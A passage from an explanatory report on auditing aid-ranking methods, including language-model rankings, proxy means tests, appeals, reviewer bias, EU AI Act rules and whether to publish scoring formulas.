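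This design gives the agency firmer guarantees than a model that ranks straight from the notes. The same form always produces the same score. Households with equal scores are visibly tied, so the agency can draw lots between them. A household that is worse off than another in one field and no better off in the others can't rank below it. The form has no field for nationality or religion, so these can affect the score only if they change how the model reads the notes. Staff can catch some of these misreadings if the model copies out the sentence from the notes that it based each answer on.

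The formula leaves out any fact that has no field on the form, such as a threat that keeps a family away from the market, while a model that ranks directly could take it into account. The form can include a box for such facts so that a person reviews the case, but the score doesn't change. Questions and visits also take staff time, and people will learn which answers earn points. People can game a proxy means test too, but that is harder because a metal roof is more difficult to hide than a skipped meal is to misreport.

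Neither design can rank a family that has no file. The case for direct ranking is strongest in an emergency clinic, where no short form could cover everything that might be wrong with a patient. The published formula is the better choice in a food or cash programme, because a few facts are enough to decide most cases and families who are refused have a strong claim to know why.

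## Auditing the ranking and letting people contest it

A published formula lets a family that was refused aid see how the agency calculated its score. It doesn't show whether the score reflects how hungry the family is, or whether a hungrier family never registered. An auditor has to collect facts from outside the agency's files to find that out. Families also need a way to challenge decisions they think are wrong.

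### An audit in seven steps

| What the auditor does | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Visits homes picked at random and looks for the occupants on the agency's list | Coverage | Many are missing, or those missing are hungrier |
| 2. Measures need in a random sample of homes and compares it with the label | Priority | Hungry households have comfortable labels |
| 3. Runs swap tests on traits that have no bearing on need | Non-discrimination | Ranks change, mostly against one group |
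| 4. Makes a household's need worse in its case file | Priority | The household's rank falls |
| 5. Runs the same files several times | Non-discrimination and priority | The order changes |
| 6. Compares recall across groups | Priority | The method misses more needy households in one group |
| 7. Repeats the tests as data age or software changes | All three | Results get worse |

Suppose an agency has 8,000 households on its list and wants to estimate how many are missing. Interviewers visit 400 homes picked at random from a map and find that 280 of the households, or 70%, are on the list. The area therefore has about 11,400 households, of which about 3,400 are missing from the list. With a sample of this size, the true number missing is probably between 2,700 and 4,200. The interviewers also ask the 120 missing households what they have eaten, so the agency learns how urgently they need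 aid. A map of homes leaves out people who sleep in the open, so interviewers should look for them at places such as water points and clinics.

Interviewers who measure need should not know a household's score, and they should visit after the ranking but before the first distribution. If they visit later, recipients will look less hungry because they have been eating the aid, and the ranking will seem worse than it was. The interviewers have to measure need itself, whereas Togo's rural test used a proxy for it.

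The auditor can run the swap tests, worsened files and repeat runs on a computer. When Aljohani and colleagues tested triage models, they turned off the randomness in the models' answers so they could attribute any change to the phrase they had added. An agency that leaves the randomness on should test the assistant with it on, and compare the changes after a swap with the changes between two runs of the same file.

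They also checked whether different phrases changed the ranks of the same cases. If the same few families change rank no matter which phrase is added, those cases are probably close calls. If they change rank only when the phrase is about religion, the model is reacting to religion.

An auditor can test the ranking by changing a family's record to show greater need, such as by replacing "skipped meals on three days" with "skipped meals on five days" or adding a sick child. The family's rank should never fall. A model that ignored both changes would also pass this test, so the auditor should count how often a large change moves the family up. A published formula can't fail by itself, but the language model that reads the notes can, for example if it misses the sick child in a longer file, so the auditor should edit the notes rather than the completed form.

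The tests need repeating because a ranking that passes can later become inaccurate. Togo's phone model lost most of its advantage over a simple map in under two years. A flood or a wave of new arrivals can make a ranking out of date in a week, and a new version of a language model can change it overnight. Rerunning the computer tests is quick with a saved set of test files. Field visits cost more, so an agency should schedule them in advance and budget for extra ones after a disaster.

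### Asking the people who were refused

Agencies find it easiest to survey recipients, whose addresses they have, but such a survey can measure only the inclusion error, not the exclusion error. In the town where 300 households received aid, a survey of recipients would show that 180 of them were in severe need. The result would be the same whether 20 or 400 of the 700 refused households were also in severe need. The method would have found 90% of the households in severe need in the first case and 31% in the second.

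Complaints can't replace a survey of refused households, because people who complain are not a random sample of those refused. A programme may receive few complaints because its ranking is accurate or because its office is a day's walk away.

To compare exclusion errors between two groups, an auditor needs enough households in each that are truly in need. The usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

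where n is the number of needy households per group, p is the average exclusion error and d is the gap the auditor wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a gap of size d if there is one. With an exclusion error near 50% and a gap of five percentage points, n is about 1,570.

The auditor doesn't know in advance which households are in need, so interviewers have to visit many more. The last two columns below use the town's rates of severe need, 40% in group A and 15% in group B, but assume a much larger population.

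| Gap to detect | Needy households per group | Visits in A | Visits in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,900 | 10,500 |
| 10 points | 390 | 980 | 2,600 |
| 20 points | 100 | 250 | 650 |

Visiting several homes on the same street saves travel, but neighbours tend to be alike, so the auditor needs even more visits. Few agencies can afford 14,000 interviews to look for a five-point gap. An audit with 200 needy households per group is still worth doing, but its margin of error is about ten points either way. If it finds no significant difference, the agency should publish that margin rather than announce that the groups fare equally.

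Swap tests are much easier to run because they need only computing time. To detect that 60% of the changes in rank go against one group and 40% against the other, an auditor needs about 194 files whose rank changes. If one file in ten changes rank, the auditor must test about 1,940 pairs of files.

### Which groups a programme implicitly favours

An auditor can also work backwards from a ranking to the values it implies. Suppose a programme gives the same priority to a family in group X, who would gain 12 units of benefit from the aid, and a family in group Y, who would gain 8. If the programme is trying to do the most good, it must be favouring group Y by counting each unit of benefit to X as two-thirds of a unit to Y.

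Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turn this reasoning into a statistical method. They first estimate how much each household would gain from a programme. They then write the value of aiding a household as

value = w × (a + b₁ × gain in consumption + b₂ × change in sick days + b₃ × change in missed school days)

Here *w* is the *welfare weight*, which depends on traits such as income and ethnicity, and *a* is the value of giving aid regardless of its effect. A computer searches for the weights that make the observed ranking most likely.

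The method has to separate favouring a group from expecting it to benefit more. This requires some traits that affect the benefit but that the programme would not favour for their own sake. Björkegren and colleagues used fine details of household composition for this, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34.

They applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of 197 pesos (about $20) a month. The government had chosen at random which of 506 villages would join first, so the researchers could measure the effects of the payments. They then analysed the ranking of 7,767 households with children.

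Indigenous households ranked 60.6 log points higher than otherwise similar ones, which gave them about 1.8 times the priority. They also gained much more from the cash, so a programme that weighted everyone's gains equally would have ranked them higher still. Their implied welfare weight was 17.4 log points (about 16%) lower than that of other households, although anyone reading the list would conclude that the programme favoured them. After the government changed the poverty score in 2003, their implied weight was 6.2 log points higher than that of other households. This was close to the median answer of 6.5 when the researchers surveyed Mexican residents in 2023 about who should have priority.

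The evidence that PROGRESA's first ranking did not strongly favour indigenous households is stronger than the evidence that it disfavoured them. When the researchers gave equal value to each extra peso of consumption, rather than to equal percentage gains, the implied weight on indigenous households turned positive, though it was still much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. Björkegren and colleagues also warn that the implied values may differ from what officials intended, because officials may have had different beliefs about who would benefit.

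An agency that allocates aid by need alone has another reason to be cautious, because the method treats equal weights on everyone's benefit as neutral. PROGRESA's ranking also implied extra weight for poorer, larger and less educated households, and impartiality might support much of that. If a ranking implies a lower weight for an ethnic group, the agency therefore has reason to visit some of the group's members and compare their need with that of others at the same rank. Few agencies could calculate the weights anyway, because they have no randomized trial to show who benefits.

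More broadly, the method can show what a goal implies. If school attendance had been PROGRESA's only goal, the program would have put richer households first, which an official choosing that goal may not realize.

### What appeals can fix, and who never makes one

Appeals work best when a file contains a false claim that the family can disprove. Bismillah Bee could show that the car in her husband's record belonged to another man. Appeals work less well against a bad formula. The widow with the metal roof has an accurate file, so a reviewer who only checks the facts will confirm her refusal. Reviewers need the power to consider whether a family is hungry, and someone should collect their findings and use them to correct the formula.

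Many people never appeal. Those who never registered have no decision to challenge. Others may not know that the agency refused them, may be unable to read the notice, or may fear losing the aid they still get if they complain. In Telangana, about three-quarters of the families whose cards the state had cancelled did not ask for a re-check.

At the same rate, appeals might achieve little in the example town. The method missed 120 households in severe need. If a quarter of them appeal and reviewers recognize two-thirds of those cases, 20 more households get aid, provided the agency has kept places for them, and the exclusion error falls from 40% to 33%. Interviewers who visited 100 of the refused households at random would find about 17 in severe need, including some who would never have appealed. An agency should therefore pay for both appeals and interviews, and send the interviewers first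 to places where refused families are most likely to be hungry.

PROGRESA officials read out the list of eligible households for review at a public meeting in each community, and few households changed category as a result. The list may have been accurate, or people may have been reluctant to say in front of others that a neighbour was too rich for help or that their own children were hungry.

Appeals are also slow, and a family can go hungry while it waits for a decision. When an agency plans to take aid away, it should tell the family which facts it relied on and keep the aid going until someone has checked them. If the decision was right, the agency loses some money, but this is much less serious than the harm to a family whose ration is wrongly cancelled. The agency can also reserve some places for new applicants who win their appeals.

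### Reviewers who agree too easily

Most designs give a person the final decision. *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight* (Soonavala and Tracey, 2025) argues for this in American programmes that rank homeless people for housing. Nowak's AllotNet leaves every rejection to a person, but Nowak does not treat human oversight as a guarantee and cites research on its limits.

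Officials in Telangana often sided with the software against families who had proof. In an experiment reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to estimate the risk posed by criminal defendants. People who saw a computer's risk score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate the score was. Using the score also led to higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. The participants were members of the public, so trained caseworkers might do better, but an agency shouldn't assume they will.

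Human reviewers can make an impartial ranking unfair if they correct its errors more often for one group than for another. Suppose the software misses 100 needy families in each of two groups, and reviewers add 40 from their own group but only 10 from the other. The other group then has 30 more needy families without aid. Auditing only the software's output would not reveal this gap, so the auditor should compare each group's recall (the share of its needy families selected for aid) before and after human review.

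An agency can also test its reviewers by giving them invented cases, some with deliberately wrong scores, and counting how many of those scores they correct. It can have them judge a sample of real files before seeing the scores, then check how often they change their minds after seeing them. For every real override, it should record the original rank, the new rank and the reason. Reviewers also need enough time, since someone with two minutes per file can do little except approve it.

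### Which rules apply

Two binding instruments adopted in 2024 deal specifically with AI, a Council of Europe treaty and the EU's AI Act. The AI Act has the more detailed rules for ranking. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance (point 5(a)) and systems that prioritize emergency calls or patients (point 5(d)). According to *Artificial Intelligence and Humanitarian Assistance* (Veber, 2024), high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, transparency, human oversight, registration and an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights.

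An AI system can be high-risk if it ranks applicants as well as if it decides who is eligible. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives an example from its draft guidelines, which were under consultation until July 2026: a system that assesses applications for income support and prioritizes them when resources are limited. The Commission considers this system high-risk because it affects who gets help and when. Leaving the decision to a person doesn't change the classification. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human oversight is a duty for high-risk systems and doesn't exempt them from the category.

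| Who ranks whom | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| An EU city ranks applicants for income support | High-risk under 5(a) |
| A charity does this on the city's behalf | High-risk under 5(a) |
| A charity ranks people for its own food parcels | Outside 5(a) |
| An emergency department in the EU ranks patients | High-risk under 5(d) |
| WFP ranks refugees | Legal immunity prevents enforcement |

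The third row follows from the wording of point 5(a), which covers only public authorities and those acting on their behalf. Nowak reads it the same way but plans to follow the obligations anyway. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) summarizes point 5(d) without that limit, so a charity that runs an emergency clinic in the EU shouldn't assume it is exempt.

The draft guidelines exempt some narrow tasks, such as translating an application or summarizing a medical report for a case handler who reviews the information. A language model that only summarizes notes might be exempt. If a formula uses its output to rank applicants, the exemption is doubtful, because the guidelines require linked systems to be assessed together and never exempt systems that profile people.

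The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply to these uses from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. According to McCann FitzGerald, a system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. A family wrongly refused by an older system could therefore wait years for the Act's protection.

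The Act would not have helped anyone in Togo or Telangana, whose governments are outside the EU. UN agencies are not parties to it, and Veber explains that their immunities would block enforcement even where the Act applied to their work. Charities fall mainly under the national law of the countries where they operate.

The UN's main guidance is a set of ethical principles for AI from 2022, which include fairness, human oversight, transparency and accountability but are not legally binding. The ICRC adopted an AI policy in 2024. According to the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence ethics and armed conflict*, the policy rests on the humanitarian principles, including impartiality, and adds others such as precaution, "do no harm" and explainability. The ICRC also insists that people must stay in control of decisions that affect lives, rights and dignity.

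These principles are too general for an auditor to work out how many hungry families a method may miss. *Explicability of Humanitarian AI* called for auditable standards in 2021, and Devidal (2024), in *Trying to square the circle*, still describes humanitarian organizations struggling to find effective safeguards. An agency that wants a pass-or-fail standard will have to set one itself, for example by publishing the largest gap in recall it will accept before it suspends a ranking.

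### Software that changes after purchase

An agency can audit a system only if it knows the system is there. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now, draws on 70 interviews and two workshops. It reports that humanitarian organizations seldom formally decide to adopt AI. Instead, suppliers add it to products the organizations already use, through updates and add-ons, and individual staff experiment with their own tools.

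Coppi argues that agencies buy software as if it were a fixed object, largely by comparing prices, which gives them little protection when the product keeps changing. Coppi advises them to assume that any outside system may use algorithms, especially if they can't inspect it. According to the report, the safest option is software that agencies develop themselves with open-source tools and trusted suppliers, but most won't be able to afford this soon.

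Coppi doesn't say how often an update has changed a ranking of people in need, and interviews can't show this. The risk is still serious because a tool that passed its audit may behave differently after an update. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to announce changes, keep the old version available, and let the agency rerun its test files before switching. The contract should also give outside auditors the access that Amnesty International lacked in Telangana.

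### How much of the formula to publish

Officials often keep formulas secret to prevent cheating, which is a reasonable concern. In the food formula from the previous section, each day of skipped meals adds four points. Exaggerating by two days would hardly change the order if every family did it, but if only half did, they would gain eight points over equally hungry families who told the truth.

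Secrecy is a weak defence, however. Jordan's National Aid Fund didn't publish its weights, and villagers still registered their cars in other people's names. People with a friend in the office are also likely to learn the rules first. A refused family, meanwhile, can't point out a mistake in a calculation it can't see. It is better to publish the formula and check the answers. Interviewers can look at a family's food stocks or measure a child's arm, and an agency can visit randomly chosen applicants without announcing which ones. If a family has exaggerated, the agency should correct its score but not remove it from the list, because it may still be hungry enough to qualify.

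A phone-based score is harder to make public because people can easily change their calling habits, and a visit would not reveal that they had. An agency could reasonably show the exact model only to independent auditors, while publishing what data the model uses and how many poor people it misses. Applicants should still be able to see their own scores and ask for a visit.

Data protection is a reason to withhold people's files but not the formula, which contains no personal data. A household should be able to see and correct its own entries. Publishing a list of names, or reading one out as PROGRESA did, lets thieves and armed groups learn who has received cash. Records that an agency keeps private are also at risk. Veber reports that Bangladesh, Lebanon, Malaysia and the United States have asked UNHCR for biometric data on refugees, and that cyberattacks on humanitarian organizations exposed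 the data of about 500,000 people.

The ethnic and religious labels that auditors need are harder to reconcile with data protection. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the EU's Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing some data to detect bias. In a conflict, it is safer to collect the labels only from households in the audit sample, store them without names and apart from the aid register, and delete them after the comparison. Where even that could get someone killed, the auditor can still run swap tests, which use invented identities.
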